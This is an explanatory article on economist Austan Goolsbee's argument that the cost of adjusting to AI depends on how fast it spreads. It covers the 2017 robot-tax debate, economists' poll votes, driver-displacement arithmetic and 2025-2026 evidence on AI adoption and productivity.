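# Austan Goolsbee on the speed of AI diffusion and on policies to slow or tax adoption

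## Goolsbee and the automation debate up to 2017

Austan Goolsbee is an American economist who has been president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, one of the US central bank's regional banks, since January 2023. He earned his doctorate at MIT and joined the University of Chicago's business school, now the Booth School, in 1995. He was a member and then chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, from 2009 through 2011, according to the Chicago Fed's *Austan Goolsbee* page. His main contribution to the debate over artificial intelligence and work is *Public Policy in an AI Economy* (2019), a short chapter which argues that the cost of adjusting to AI depends on how fast it spreads. He had been giving briefer public answers about automation since 2014.

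Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy as more people and firms use it. Its speed depends only partly on how good the technology is. Goolsbee studied diffusion long before AI was a topic for economists. Using data on American households in 1997, Goolsbee and Klenow (2002), in *Evidence on Learning and Network Externalities in the Diffusion of Home Computers*, found that people were more likely to buy a first computer if many households around them, or many of their friends and relatives, already had one. The effect came from experienced and heavy users and was related to email and the internet, not to any particular type of software. The same computer could therefore spread at different speeds in different cities.

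Displacement is the loss of particular jobs to a technology. If a bank installs software and lets ten clerks go, it has displaced ten people, even if other firms hire eleven that week. The adjustment burden is what those ten then go through: time without pay, learning a new trade or moving to another town, and often a lower wage afterward. Statistics on total employment include almost none of this. A robot tax is a tax on machines or software that replace workers, meant to slow the replacement, raise revenue, or both. Goolsbee has written about how fast AI will spread, which is a separate question from whether a government should deliberately slow it. His chapter mentions taxing robots only once, in a list of other people's unorthodox ideas.

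### Gates's robot tax and the replies to it

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and the best known of those other people, proposed a robot tax in a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz, transcribed by its editor, Delaney (2017), in *Bill Gates*. Governments collect income tax and social security tax from a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, but not from a robot that takes over the work, and Gates thought they should tax the robot "at a similar level". The money could pay for work that still needs people, such as care for the elderly, smaller school classes and help for children with special needs.

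He knew that such a tax would discourage automation and was willing to accept that. He said governments should be ready to "even slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat" while they worked out which communities would suffer most and which retraining programmes worked. He expected warehouse work, driving and room cleaning to become replaceable at about the same time, certainly within twenty years, and he wanted policies ready for the workers this would free up.

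Politicians were already considering something similar. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament called for EU-wide rules on robots but rejected a tax on their owners that would have paid for retraining. The robotics industry, which had warned that the tax would stunt innovation, was pleased, according to *Taxing robots?* (2017), a survey of the debate by the Brussels think tank Bruegel.

Most of the economists in that survey disliked Gates's idea. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, wrote the fullest rebuttal, *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers 2017). He first objected that robots are an arbitrary target, since boarding-pass kiosks, word processors and mobile banking save labour too. He doubted that any expert could separate machines that replace workers from machines that make them more productive, let alone that the tax authorities could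 administer the distinction. He added that competition leaves innovators with only a small part of the benefit they create, so the case for subsidising new equipment is as strong as the case for taxing it.

Summers gave the example of 50 people who can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop anyone from building the robots, and society would go without the extra output. He argued that it would be better to allow the robots and use taxes and transfers to protect the people they displace. He wrote that Gates's plan risked being "protectionism against progress".

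The arithmetic is hard to fault, but the example compares an economy without the robots to one with them, and Gates was worried about the transition, when displaced workers have lost one job and not yet found another. The example also assumes that the transfers get paid. Summers thought governments would have to take structural joblessness seriously, but he considered retraining, targeted wage subsidies, infrastructure spending and possibly direct public employment better remedies than a robot tax.

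Other critics in Bruegel's survey objected to how a robot tax would work in practice. Yanis Varoufakis, a former Greek finance minister, pointed out that taxing a robot like the worker it replaced requires a reference salary, presumably the worker's last one, and that firms and tax offices would dispute that figure for as long as the robot ran. A flat charge on each robot sold would work no better, since manufacturers would build the intelligence into some other machine and stop selling "robots". The economist Tyler Cowen worried that employers who bought fewer robots might spend the money on energy and transport and move the work abroad instead of hiring at home.

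The objection most relevant to Goolsbee concerned speed. Productivity growth, the yearly rise in output per hour worked, was low in rich countries, and business investment had fallen. The economics writer Noah Smith thought this suggested that firms were adopting new technology too slowly, in which case a tax would make things worse. Summers called it a major paradox that machines seemed to be destroying jobs at an unprecedented rate while productivity barely grew. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would have risen quickly. Instead, US labour productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year after 2008, half the rate of the previous 13 years, according to *The Case Against Taxing Robots*, a paper from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank that campaigns against such taxes. The objection is convincing for the decade before 2017, but Gates was forecasting the two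 decades after it, and slow growth in the past is only weak evidence against his forecast.

Gates has since repeated the proposal. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports that in August 2026 Gates extended it to AI tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure the use of their models. The newer version is based on a difference in how the US tax code treats workers and robots. An employer pays payroll tax on a worker's earnings but can usually write off a robot at once as a business expense. Gates now concedes the economists' main point and calls the loss "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed".

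### What technologists and economists expected

People often describe the 2017 debate as a quarrel between technologists who foresaw mass unemployment and economists who had heard such predictions before, and Goolsbee's chapter presents it in roughly this way. He traced the pessimism to the technology and business world, citing a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that automation might destroy 73 million jobs by 2030. The other widely quoted number came from two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who in 2013 put 47 percent of US employment at risk from new technology. That figure measures exposure, though people quoted it as if it gave the number of people who would be out of work in a particular year.

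The Pew Research Center canvassed nearly 2,000 technologists, engineers and other experts in August 2014 and found them "deeply divided" over what AI would do to the economy, according to Nextgov's *The Robots Are Coming, but Are They Really Taking Our Jobs?* (2014). In a second Pew canvass, of more than 1,400 experts, 30 percent thought technology would kill more jobs than it created, and the other 70 percent expected the benefits to outweigh the costs, though they thought the costs would be high, according to Axios' *How automation could endanger capitalism*. Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were the loudest voices on the subject, but they were not representative of people who knew the technology.

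The economists based their case on history. ITIF calculated that between 1850 and 2015 US employment grew at the same rate as the labour force, even as tractors, automatic lifts and automatic telephone exchanges arrived. The usual explanation is that a firm that automates cuts its costs, and the saving becomes lower prices, higher wages or higher profits. Whoever receives the saving spends or invests it, which employs people, often in a different trade and place. The record is long and fairly consistent, but it covers only total employment, so it doesn't show how long a displaced telephone operator spent looking for work or what the next job paid.

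### Goolsbee's four votes

Goolsbee's position before the chapter is recorded in his answers to a set of polls. The Initiative on Global Markets, a research centre at Chicago Booth, ran a panel of about forty senior economists at leading US universities, chosen to include Democrats, Republicans and independents. Panellists received each statement by email, voted on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", rated their confidence from 1 to 10 and could add a comment. They were meant to choose "uncertain" if they knew the field but found the evidence ambiguous, and "no opinion" if they felt unqualified to judge.

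In February 2014 the Initiative on Global Markets (2014) asked its panellists whether they agreed that "advancing automation has not historically reduced employment in the United States". Goolsbee agreed, with confidence 7, and commented, "Over the long run, that is true". In total, 34 panellists agreed, three were uncertain and one disagreed. Several others made the same qualification about time. David Autor of MIT, who strongly agreed, wrote that automation does reduce employment temporarily. Larry Samuelson of Yale noted that displacement could be significant and the adjustment costly, even though long-run employment had held up.

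The other statement that day was that information technology and automation were a central reason why median wages had stagnated over the previous decade. Fifteen panellists agreed, 13 were uncertain and nine disagreed. Goolsbee again agreed, again at 7. In 2014, then, he thought automation had not reduced the number of jobs but had helped to hold down median pay.

The later poll was about the future. The centre's successor, the Kent A. Clark Center, now publishes it without a date as *Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, but the ESA National Economic Panel's *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'* (2017) places the US vote in September 2017. The ESA panel, which is Australian, borrowed the questions a month later. The first statement was that growing use of robots and AI would probably cause a large rise in long-term unemployment in advanced countries. Goolsbee disagreed,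 with a confidence of 9.

This time Goolsbee was in the minority. By a simple count, 16 panellists agreed, 12 were uncertain and nine, including him, disagreed. He was also unusually sure of his answer, with a reported confidence of 9. Among the others who disagreed, only William Nordhaus of Yale matched that, and none of the 16 who agreed reported a confidence above 8.

Of the 16 economists who expected more long-term unemployment in the 2017 poll, 12 had agreed in 2014 that automation had not reduced employment in the past. Some economists had perhaps grown warier between the polls. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who agreed with a confidence of 9 in 2014, was uncertain by 2017 and cited new research that found industrial robots reducing employment. But the two votes are consistent, because the 2017 statement began with the condition "Holding labor market institutions and job training fixed". Past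 waves of technology did little lasting damage to employment largely because workers changed their skills, as the Melbourne economist Jeff Borland observed in his commentary on the Australian results, and holding training fixed rules out that remedy. In *Robots, artificial intelligence and the 'future of work'*, Borland thought this partly explained why the Americans were so much gloomier than their Australian colleagues, 58 percent of whom disagreed with the statement. Samuelson, who agreed with the statement, said that suitable institutions and retraining could soften the effect considerably.

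Goolsbee left no comment, so his reasons for disagreeing are unknown. The other dissenters' reasons varied widely. Nordhaus was confident about the next twenty years but would not predict further ahead. Barry Eichengreen of Berkeley expected plenty of work that requires compassion and intuition. Robert Shimer of Chicago predicted that wages and labour force participation would fall for some workers, but that unemployment would not rise. Participation can fall without unemployment rising because official statistics count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. An economist could therefore disagree with the statement and still expect a good deal of hardship.

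Goolsbee strongly agreed with the remaining statement, that the gains from robots and AI would be large enough to compensate the workers they hurt for lost wages, and gave his confidence as 10, the maximum. Thirty-three panellists agreed to some degree, four were uncertain and nobody disagreed. However, the statement said only that the gains "could" compensate the losers, and several panellists stressed that word in their comments. Autor thought that the losers would almost surely get nothing. Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth pointed to the poor precedent of trade adjustment assistance, the US programme for workers who lose jobs to imports. Abhijit Banerjee of MIT, one of the four who were uncertain, objected that having a job matters even when earnings stay the same, which is close to Gates's current defence of his tax.

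The four votes show Goolsbee's positions and how firmly he held them, but not his view on robot taxes, because neither poll included a question about them. Someone who believes the gains from automation can cover the losses might want to leave automation alone and redistribute afterwards, as Summers did, or might want to tax the machines to raise the money, and Goolsbee's answers are consistent with either policy.

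Neither poll included a question about how fast the change would come, although several panellists plainly thought the answer depended on it. Jonathan Levin of Stanford agreed that long-term unemployment would rise but found it hard to forecast how quickly old jobs would go and new ones appear. José Scheinkman of Columbia, who was uncertain, thought the historical evidence suggested a fairly short-lived increase. In 2018 the panel considered a statement closer to the question of pace, that self-driving cars would do as much for American welfare over the next decade as smartphones had over the last. Cockrell (2018) reports in *Will self-driving cars be as transformative as smartphones?* that only 14 percent agreed, a third disagreed and 40 percent were uncertain. Many of the doubts in the comments that the Kent A. Clark Center published were about adoption. Kashyap expected onerous regulation,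 and Eichengreen pictured pedestrians stepping out in front of cars that they knew would stop.

In 2017, Michael Greenstone of the University of Chicago agreed, with a modest confidence of 4, that long-term unemployment would rise. He explained that the "key is the length of adjustment", which recent research suggested could be considerable. That length depends on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs and on how many of them are looking at once, which in turn depends on how fast firms adopt the technology. Goolsbee discussed the speed of adoption that same month at the conference on the economics of AI for which he wrote his chapter.

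## The 2019 chapter on the speed of adoption and where its effects fall

Goolsbee wrote the chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference held on 13 and 14 September 2017. He released it as a working paper in May 2018, and the University of Chicago Press published the final version in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019. He must have kept revising it after the conference, because his figure of 73 million lost jobs comes from a McKinsey report that wasn't published until December 2017.

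Goolsbee thought it unfortunate that jobs had dominated the discussion of AI. In his view, AI would affect the economy mainly through better products, such as more accurate medical diagnoses, safer roads and less time spent driving in traffic. These raise people's real incomes even if nobody's pay changes. He still discussed displacement first, and his argument about it depends on the speed of adoption.

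The chapter begins with economists' usual argument from history. Technology had displaced tens or even hundreds of millions of low-skill jobs, yet structural unemployment, the kind that persists when the economy is healthy, did not seem to rise. Goolsbee worried, however, that too much change could come at once.

### The arithmetic of the drivers

Goolsbee tested the idea by supposing that self-driving vehicles would eliminate the jobs of all truck, bus and taxi drivers in the United States, who numbered about 3.5 million in 2015. Over fifteen years, that comes to about 19,400 jobs a month. These losses would add 0.38 percent to the country's monthly separations (jobs that end through quitting, layoff, retirement or other causes), which were about 5.1 million in 2017. Goolsbee granted that this would disrupt the drivers' livelihoods, but he considered the effect on the whole economy small.

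Goolsbee wrote that the impact would be "quite significant" if the same jobs vanished in two years. He did not calculate the monthly figure, which is about 146,000 jobs. That is seven and a half times as many as in the fifteen-year case, but still only 2.9 percent of monthly separations. The fifteen-year case looked harmless as a share of separations, and by that measure the two-year case doesn't look very alarming either.

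Losing the driving jobs in two years looks much worse when compared with the economy's net job gain. Goolsbee wrote that the economy generated about 5.3 million jobs a month, but that figure counts hires. When a waiter quits and the restaurant replaces him, the statistics record one separation and one hire, but the number of jobs stays the same. The net gain is hires minus separations, or about 200,000 jobs a month on Goolsbee's rounded figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) first put the net gain for all of 2017 at 2.2 million, or about 180,000 a month. The loss of the driving jobs would cancel roughly three quarters of the monthly gain.

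Layoffs offer a third comparison. In a fuller review of the year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) counted 63.0 million separations, of which 38.2 million were quits. Most people who quit chose to leave, so quits are weak evidence of how well the labour market absorbs people who are forced out. Another 20.7 million separations, about 1.7 million a month, were layoffs and discharges, the category that fits a driver who loses a job to a machine.

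The same calculation gives a very different result for the 73 million jobs that Goolsbee cited from McKinsey. Spread over the thirteen years to 2030, they come to about 468,000 a month, which is 9 percent of separations and more than twice the net job gain. That is a large change even over such a long period. But 73 million was the top of McKinsey's range for the United States, which started at 39 million, according to Transport Topics' *Automation Could Kill 73 Million US Jobs by 2030*. About 20 million of the displaced workers could move fairly easily into similar occupations.

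| Scenario | Jobs lost per month | Share of separations | Share of layoffs and discharges | Share of net job gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million drivers over 15 years | 19,400 | 0.38% | 1.1% | 10% |
| 3.5 million drivers over 2 years | 146,000 | 2.9% | 8.5% | 73% |
| 39 million jobs over 13 years | 250,000 | 4.9% | 14% | 125% |
| 73 million jobs over 13 years | 468,000 | 9.2% | 27% | 234% |

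The fifteen-year loss of driving jobs is modest by every measure in the table, so Goolsbee's conclusion about it holds. The choice of measure matters more for the faster and larger cases. Comparing them with separations makes the losses look too small, because employers refill most of the jobs people leave, whereas the driving jobs would disappear. Comparing them with the net gain in jobs probably makes the losses look too large, because that gain isn't fixed, and employers may hire more people when there are more applicants. Layoffs are the fairest of the three measures for judging the burden on workers, and by that measure the two-year case is serious but not catastrophic.

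A slow change also lets firms cut more jobs without dismissals, an advantage that none of these ratios measures. Retirements, deaths, disabilities and transfers took workers out of 4.2 million jobs in 2017, a little under 3 percent of employment. If drivers leave for these reasons at that rate, about a third of them will be gone within fifteen years, and many more will quit. A haulage firm could shed much of its workforce over that time by not replacing them. Over two years, the same kinds of departure would remove fewer than 6 percent of drivers, so firms would have to dismiss more of them.

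McKinsey's researchers put as much weight on speed as Goolsbee did. They had found that existing technology could in principle automate about half of all work activities worldwide. McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) presented scenarios, not forecasts, in which automation displaced between almost none and about 30 percent of those activities by 2030, depending on how fast firms adopted it. Goolsbee complained that many analysts treated the quality of AI as the only influence on adoption, but McKinsey's researchers, whose number he used to represent the pessimists, also considered cost, wages, regulation and public acceptance. They thought full employment was possible if most displaced workers found new jobs within a year.

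### What a displaced worker loses

The main objection to the driver example is that an economy-wide average hides what happens to each driver. Losing a job can be the worst financial event of a driver's life, even if such losses are a trivial share of 5.1 million separations.

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, measured how much workers' earnings tend to fall after they lose a job. They used Social Security earnings records from 1974 to 2008 for men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years with an employer with at least 50 workers. They counted a man as displaced if he left during a mass layoff, defined as a lasting cut of at least 30 percent of the firm's staff. They compared his earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs that year and for the next two.

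In the first year, the men displaced while the economy was growing earned 25 percent less than they had before, relative to the comparison group, and those displaced in a recession earned 39 percent less. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still about 10 percent for men displaced during growth and 15 to 20 percent for men displaced in a recession. Davis and von Wachter added up twenty years of these losses, discounting later years at 5 percent. They found that a man lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old earnings if national unemployment was below 6 percent when he was displaced, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

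If employers lay off their weaker workers first, some of the gap would have opened anyway. The study controls for lasting differences between individuals, and comparing all workers at shrinking firms with all workers at other firms gave nearly the same losses. The sample is a bigger limitation, because it covers long-serving employees of sizeable firms, and Davis and von Wachter wrote that many, perhaps most, job losses cause little hardship. A taxi driver with one year's experience would probably lose less than a trucker with twenty years' experience.

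Goolsbee argues that people adjust to displacement. To those who fear that AI will displace white-collar workers next, he replied that higher-skill workers have historically found it easier than lower-skill workers to change industry or move to another area. This is more reassuring for accountants than for the drivers in his own example. Workers can also adjust in his sense and still lose a lot of earnings. Most people who lose jobs do return to work, and Davis and von Wachter concluded that most of the lost earnings came from lower wages or shorter hours in the new job. Displaced workers did better if they quickly found a stable job in their old industry, which they can't do if their occupation disappears.

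The study does, however, support Goolsbee's view that speed matters. Across the years it covers, displaced men lost about 0.23 more years of earnings for each additional percentage point of unemployment. If all 3.5 million drivers lost their jobs in two years and none found other work, unemployment would rise by a little over two points. On that pattern, every displaced worker would lose about another six months' pay, including those displaced from other occupations. Unemployment accounts for only about a quarter of the year-to-year variation in losses, and unemployment caused by automation might not have the same effect. Still, the pattern suggests that the adjustment burden grows faster than the number of jobs lost. A slow change would avoid the additional loss, but each displaced worker could still lose more than a year's pay.

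### Why adoption might be slow

Goolsbee gave three reasons to expect a slow change. The simplest is cost. Self-driving cars would probably cost substantially more than ordinary ones, and by some measures ride-share drivers could barely cover fuel, maintenance, insurance and depreciation even at existing car prices. A company that wanted to do without drivers would have to pay for the expensive cars up front. Goolsbee wrote that whether the savings on drivers' pay would justify that expense depends on prices nobody yet knew. Equipment costs slow adoption less as equipment gets cheaper, and they have never much slowed the adoption of software that runs on computers a firm already owns.

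Inertia can also delay the adoption of a better product for a long time. For decades economists have shown that index funds, which hold the whole market, do better than funds whose managers pick stocks, yet people still keep trillions of dollars in the expensive managed funds. Millions pay more than the market rate on mortgages they could refinance, or have phone plans that don't match their usage. Tens of millions did not use the internet at all.

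All of these examples concern households, though, and it is firms that would dismiss drivers. A family that overpays on its mortgage can absorb the loss, but a haulage firm that ignores cheaper driverless trucks may lose its contracts to a rival that bought them. Inertia is therefore a better guide to how soon people will stop driving their own cars, which is how Goolsbee used it, than to how soon firms will replace their staff.

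In earlier work on home computers, which the chapter does not cite, Goolsbee and Klenow found that first-time buyers followed their neighbours. The finding held up after they allowed for many differences between individuals in their 110,000 households, and shared but unmeasured traits, such as a local taste for gadgets, were unlikely to explain it. If each purchase makes the next more likely, adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. The driver example, however, assumes an even loss over fifteen years. If half the jobs went in the middle three years, the monthly loss in those years would be about 49,000, which is two and a half times the average and about a quarter of the net job gain.

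### Places unlike the training sample

Goolsbee's remaining reason to expect slower adoption is that an AI system can be only as good as the data it learns from, so it may suit some customers much better than others. He gave the example of a Microsoft program that learned from Twitter. He wrote that Microsoft had to shut it down almost immediately in the United States because it became abusive, but that the same program performed well in China, where Twitter is heavily censored.

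The American half of the story is accurate. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay in March 2016, and within 24 hours pranksters, many of them from the message boards 4chan and 8chan, drew it into offensive conversations. Vanian (2016) reports in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages of its own.

The Chinese half of the story needs correcting, because XiaoIce was a separate, similar program that came before Tay. Microsoft launched it in China in May 2014 and tried Tay because XiaoIce had done so well. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* that it ran on Chinese services such as WeChat, QQ and Weibo. Vanian agreed with Goolsbee that XiaoIce stayed polite because it learned from a heavily censored web. But Zhou and colleagues, who worked at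 Microsoft, also describe designing its personality deliberately. They sorted the conversations of millions of users by whether they contained swearing, bullying and similar behavior, found that the well-behaved users were mostly young women, and gave XiaoIce the persona of a sympathetic 18-year-old girl.

XiaoIce also had problems. *Uh Oh* (Darrow, 2017) reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent removed it from its messaging service around the start of August 2017, the month before Goolsbee's conference, after it told users that its "China dream is to go to America". Liu's *‘My China Dream is moving to the United States’* also describes its removal from the service, QQ. Tencent's problem was political, so the incident does not contradict Goolsbee's statement that the program had not turned abusive.

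The Tay episode shows that a chatbot can pick up the character of the data it learns from. It is weaker evidence for the premise Goolsbee needed, that a product serves people badly when they differ from its training sample, because Tay learned from its own users and some of them set out to corrupt it. Self-driving cars fit his argument better. If the early buyers live in cities and in Silicon Valley, developers will collect a lot of data on highways, urban streets and Bay Area weather, and the resulting car may work less well on a dirt road or in snow.

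Goolsbee therefore expected adoption to divide regions along existing lines, between Republican and Democratic states, more and less educated places, and rich and poor neighbourhoods. He reasoned that developers fit the product to the early adopters, who supply the data, so people who live differently find it less useful and adopt it last. The early adopters will also tend to be richer, since the new products are likely to be expensive.

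Goolsbee compared the early group's advantage to lower inflation. For example, two families might have the same income, but one lives in a city where AI makes the things it buys 1 percent cheaper each year, after adjusting for quality, and the other lives in a rural county where AI has no effect. After ten years the city family's money would buy nearly 11 percent more, but the two families would look equal in income statistics. Goolsbee also expected the early group to gain more consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays.

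He offered no data for the prediction, which evidence from 2025 and 2026 can now test. The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't determine how long the lag will last. Once cities are full of self-driving cars, a manufacturer has good reason to collect data on dirt roads so it can sell to rural drivers. The lag would persist where the unserved customers are too few or too poor to make the effort profitable. Local spillovers of the kind Goolsbee and Klenow found would prolong it, since a household with no adopters nearby has nobody to learn from.

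The chapter is mainly about late benefits, which are a different problem from concentrated job losses. In the simplest case, slow adoption delays the benefits but eases the burden of adjustment. If self-driving taxis don't work in a small town, its residents wait longer for cheap rides, but its taxi drivers keep their jobs longer.

The same town could also lose jobs to self-driving vehicles early and gain their benefits late. Self-driving trucks could handle highways years before self-driving cars could handle the dirt roads where some truckers live. The effect on a town with many such truckers would barely show in Goolsbee's national average, because 19,400 lost jobs a month are the same share of separations whether they come from everywhere or from a few dozen trucking towns. But location matters a good deal to the workers. Davis and von Wachter cite a study of Pennsylvania in the early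 1980s by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, in which displaced workers at first lost more than half their earnings and were still down 30 percent five years later. Workers in counties with lower unemployment and faster job growth did significantly better, but they also lost earnings.

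## How Goolsbee's view of slow diffusion has fared, 2025 to 2026

Goolsbee wrote the chapter as a professor and has since returned to its subject as one of the officials who set US interest rates. In a speech at Stanford, *Remarks on Productivity Growth and Monetary Policy*, Goolsbee (2025) pointed out that US productivity had grown faster since the end of 2022 than in the 11 years before the pandemic. Working from home, moves to better-suited jobs, and a jump in start-ups could each have given productivity a one-time lift, while a new technology could keep raising it for years.

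His model for this was electricity, a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy uses it and it prompts further inventions. Electricity first raised productivity in power generation, then in the industries that used the most power, and much later elsewhere, once companies had reorganised to take advantage of it. Goolsbee saw a hint that something similar had begun, because seven or eight of the ten industries with the biggest improvement in productivity growth looked tech or AI intensive. But he noted that economists were still sceptical, mainly because too few firms had adopted AI to explain such a large rise.

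Goolsbee was blunter on 25 June 2026 in a talk at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, which has posted a video. According to a third-party transcript from CEOInterviews.AI, *Balancing Act* (2026), he said that electricity, telephones and engines took much longer to spread than people would think, and "certainly longer than the biggest AI promoters are alleging". By then, productivity growth was 0.75 to 1 percentage point above its pre-pandemic trend. He would not credit AI with the rise, because "AI adoption hasn't been fast enough yet".

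In September he complained to Fortune that technologists had spent 10 or 15 years announcing that one technology after another would displace millions of jobs. *Chicago Fed’s Austan Goolsbee wants to get back to ‘old-school’ economics* (Pringle, 2026) reports that his examples were autonomous vehicles, blockchain and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership). He conceded that some sectors had adopted AI so quickly that they were "feeling the pinch".

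Autonomous vehicles are the only item on that list that bears much on his own argument. If the job losses in his driver example had begun in 2017 and been spread evenly over fifteen years, about 2.1 million driving jobs would be gone by now. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but they have displaced far fewer drivers than that.

The failed predictions are evidence about the people who make predictions and only indirectly about AI, as Goolsbee more or less accepts. In an August 2026 Masters of Scale interview, *Inflation, recession, and Trump's attacks*, he said that anyone who expects AI to leave workers permanently jobless should acknowledge how often people have wrongly predicted this before, but he allowed that it could be true this time. The bad record is a reason to start out doubtful, but how doubtful to remain depends on what firms are doing now.

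### How far AI has spread

Surveys differ widely on how many businesses use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, estimates from Census Bureau data that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. Over 20 percent expected to use it in the first half of 2026, according to Gowder's summary of the note. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that four research teams in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives that winter and found that 69 percent of businesses reported using AI.

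The figures probably conflict less than they appear to. The Census Bureau surveys firms of every size and gives a small shop the same weight as a bank. An executive can truthfully report "using AI" when a few employees use a chatbot to edit emails. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and called adoption "already widespread but shallow".

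Federal Reserve Board staff reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They found that adoption was growing rapidly among consumers and firms, though most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and they thought most of the transition was still ahead. These findings support what Goolsbee said about the present, but they can't show how fast the rest of the transition will go. A technology that spreads from neighbour to neighbour, as home computers did in Goolsbee's research, also looks slow at the start. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, only three and a half years after ChatGPT launched.

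The productivity figures are harder to interpret. Output per hour in US business has grown by about 2.5 percent a year since 2023, against 1.1 percent from 2011 to 2019, according to *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026), a research letter from the Chicago Fed. But output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, so economists look at total factor productivity, which measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It has grown by 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent, according to *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026). Over the four quarters to the end of 2025 it grew by 0.32 percent.

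Carollo and colleagues also concluded that the pickup in productivity mostly predated the spread of generative AI. A Fed study from July 2026, which Pringle cites, weakens the hint that Goolsbee saw in the industry rankings. It found faster productivity growth in the sectors most exposed to AI, but their lead had been consistent over time. Alex Imas, however, argued in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* in March 2026 that a large upward revision to the national data showed signs of gains from AI. Goolsbee said in August that productivity growth had been unimpressive for about six months. He was right in June not to credit AI with the rise in productivity, and even his suspicion that technology was behind it may have been too generous.

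### Cost, inertia and fit

The chapter's three obstacles to adoption were cost, inertia and poor fit. Cost has become less of an obstacle since then, more so than the other two, at least for software. An accounting firm, for example, can rent an AI model by the month and cancel if it disappoints. The models are also getting cheaper to run. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make them three times more efficient each year.

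Some customers get AI without really deciding to, because it is added to software they already use. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft raised the price of its personal 365 subscription by 30 percent in January 2025, its first increase, and that Intuit raised the price of QuickBooks by 45 percent that August. Goldman Sachs noted that official statistics count these increases entirely as inflation, with no allowance for the value of the added AI features. The increases also complicate the claim that AI is getting cheaper, since software can become more expensive even when the model inside it costs less to run.

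AI companies and their suppliers now pay the capital cost in place of the customer, and they will want to recover it. Companies had announced roughly $1.5 trillion of data-centre investment by the end of May 2026, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). Goolsbee told Masters of Scale that companies spending on this scale can't be planning to give AI away, so either it will be expensive or investors have overvalued the companies. He was already hearing from businesses that had invested heavily, found tokens expensive and not yet seen results.

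Inertia has slowed AI adoption among firms more than the chapter's household examples suggested, because firms have more to reorganise, as they did with electricity. Goolsbee said manufacturers were still looking for the best uses of AI and waiting to see whether it would turn into robotics.

Much of that delay depends on how well AI fits the work. The head of a major arbitration agency told Goolsbee that AI was already as good as human arbitrators or better, because it could take in all the reports and facts of a case. Arbitrators work from text, which suits a language model better than machine-shop work does. Slow diffusion is therefore a fair description of the average firm but not of some professions.

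### Hiring and young workers

Goolsbee told Fortune that he did not believe AI was the main cause of low hiring. At the Chicago Council he blamed uncertainty over tariffs and other rules, which led businesses to keep their staff but hire nobody new. As a result, layoffs are as low as in a boom and hiring is as low as in a recession.

Uncertainty would produce that pattern, but so would firms using AI instead of replacing workers who leave, which hurts people looking for a first job. Low layoffs alone don't rule out the second explanation.

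A better test of whether AI is driving the hiring slump is to compare workers whose jobs it affects with workers whose jobs it doesn't. The economist Jed Kolko said in EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) that for the most part there were no meaningful differences between the two groups. He also said that a job's exposure to AI is difficult to measure, and an imprecise measure would hide some of the difference. Carollo and colleagues found small and somewhat mixed effects on the labour market overall, but some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations. Goolsbee is probably right about the country as a whole, but his view may not fit the experience of some early-career workers, such as young programmers.

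In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, executives reported that AI's gains came mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. This may help explain why displacement has been limited so far, since firms that use AI to sell more have little reason to lay off workers. That could change as firms learn to use AI.

The unemployment rate won't soon show whether AI is diffusing slowly. Economists surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 expected it to differ little between slow and rapid AI progress, according to the blog Money and Banking, which concluded that such indicators would reveal the pace of AI too late for the Fed to act. Job creation is also a poor guide at the moment. Goolsbee said it had fallen dramatically during an immigration crackdown, and he preferred to watch the rates of hiring, layoffs and unemployment. Because of that fall, the 2017 net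 gain of about 200,000 jobs a month is no longer a sound benchmark for judging how many lost driving jobs the economy could absorb.

### Where people use AI, lose jobs and build data centres

Goolsbee predicted in 2019 that AI would reach richer and better-educated places first. National surveys of firms can't test this, but his reports from his own region provide some evidence. The Chicago Fed's district covers Iowa and most of Michigan, Indiana, Illinois and Wisconsin, and has more manufacturing than any other Fed district. Baslandze and colleagues found that executives expect larger gains from AI in finance and high-skill services. If the district's manufacturers are still searching for uses for AI, the Midwest will tend to benefit later than cities with many banks and law firms.

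That would fit his prediction, but the manufacturers lag because of the kind of work they do, not because a training sample leaves them out. Useful factory robots would shorten the lag, but collecting more data on Midwestern customers would not help much.

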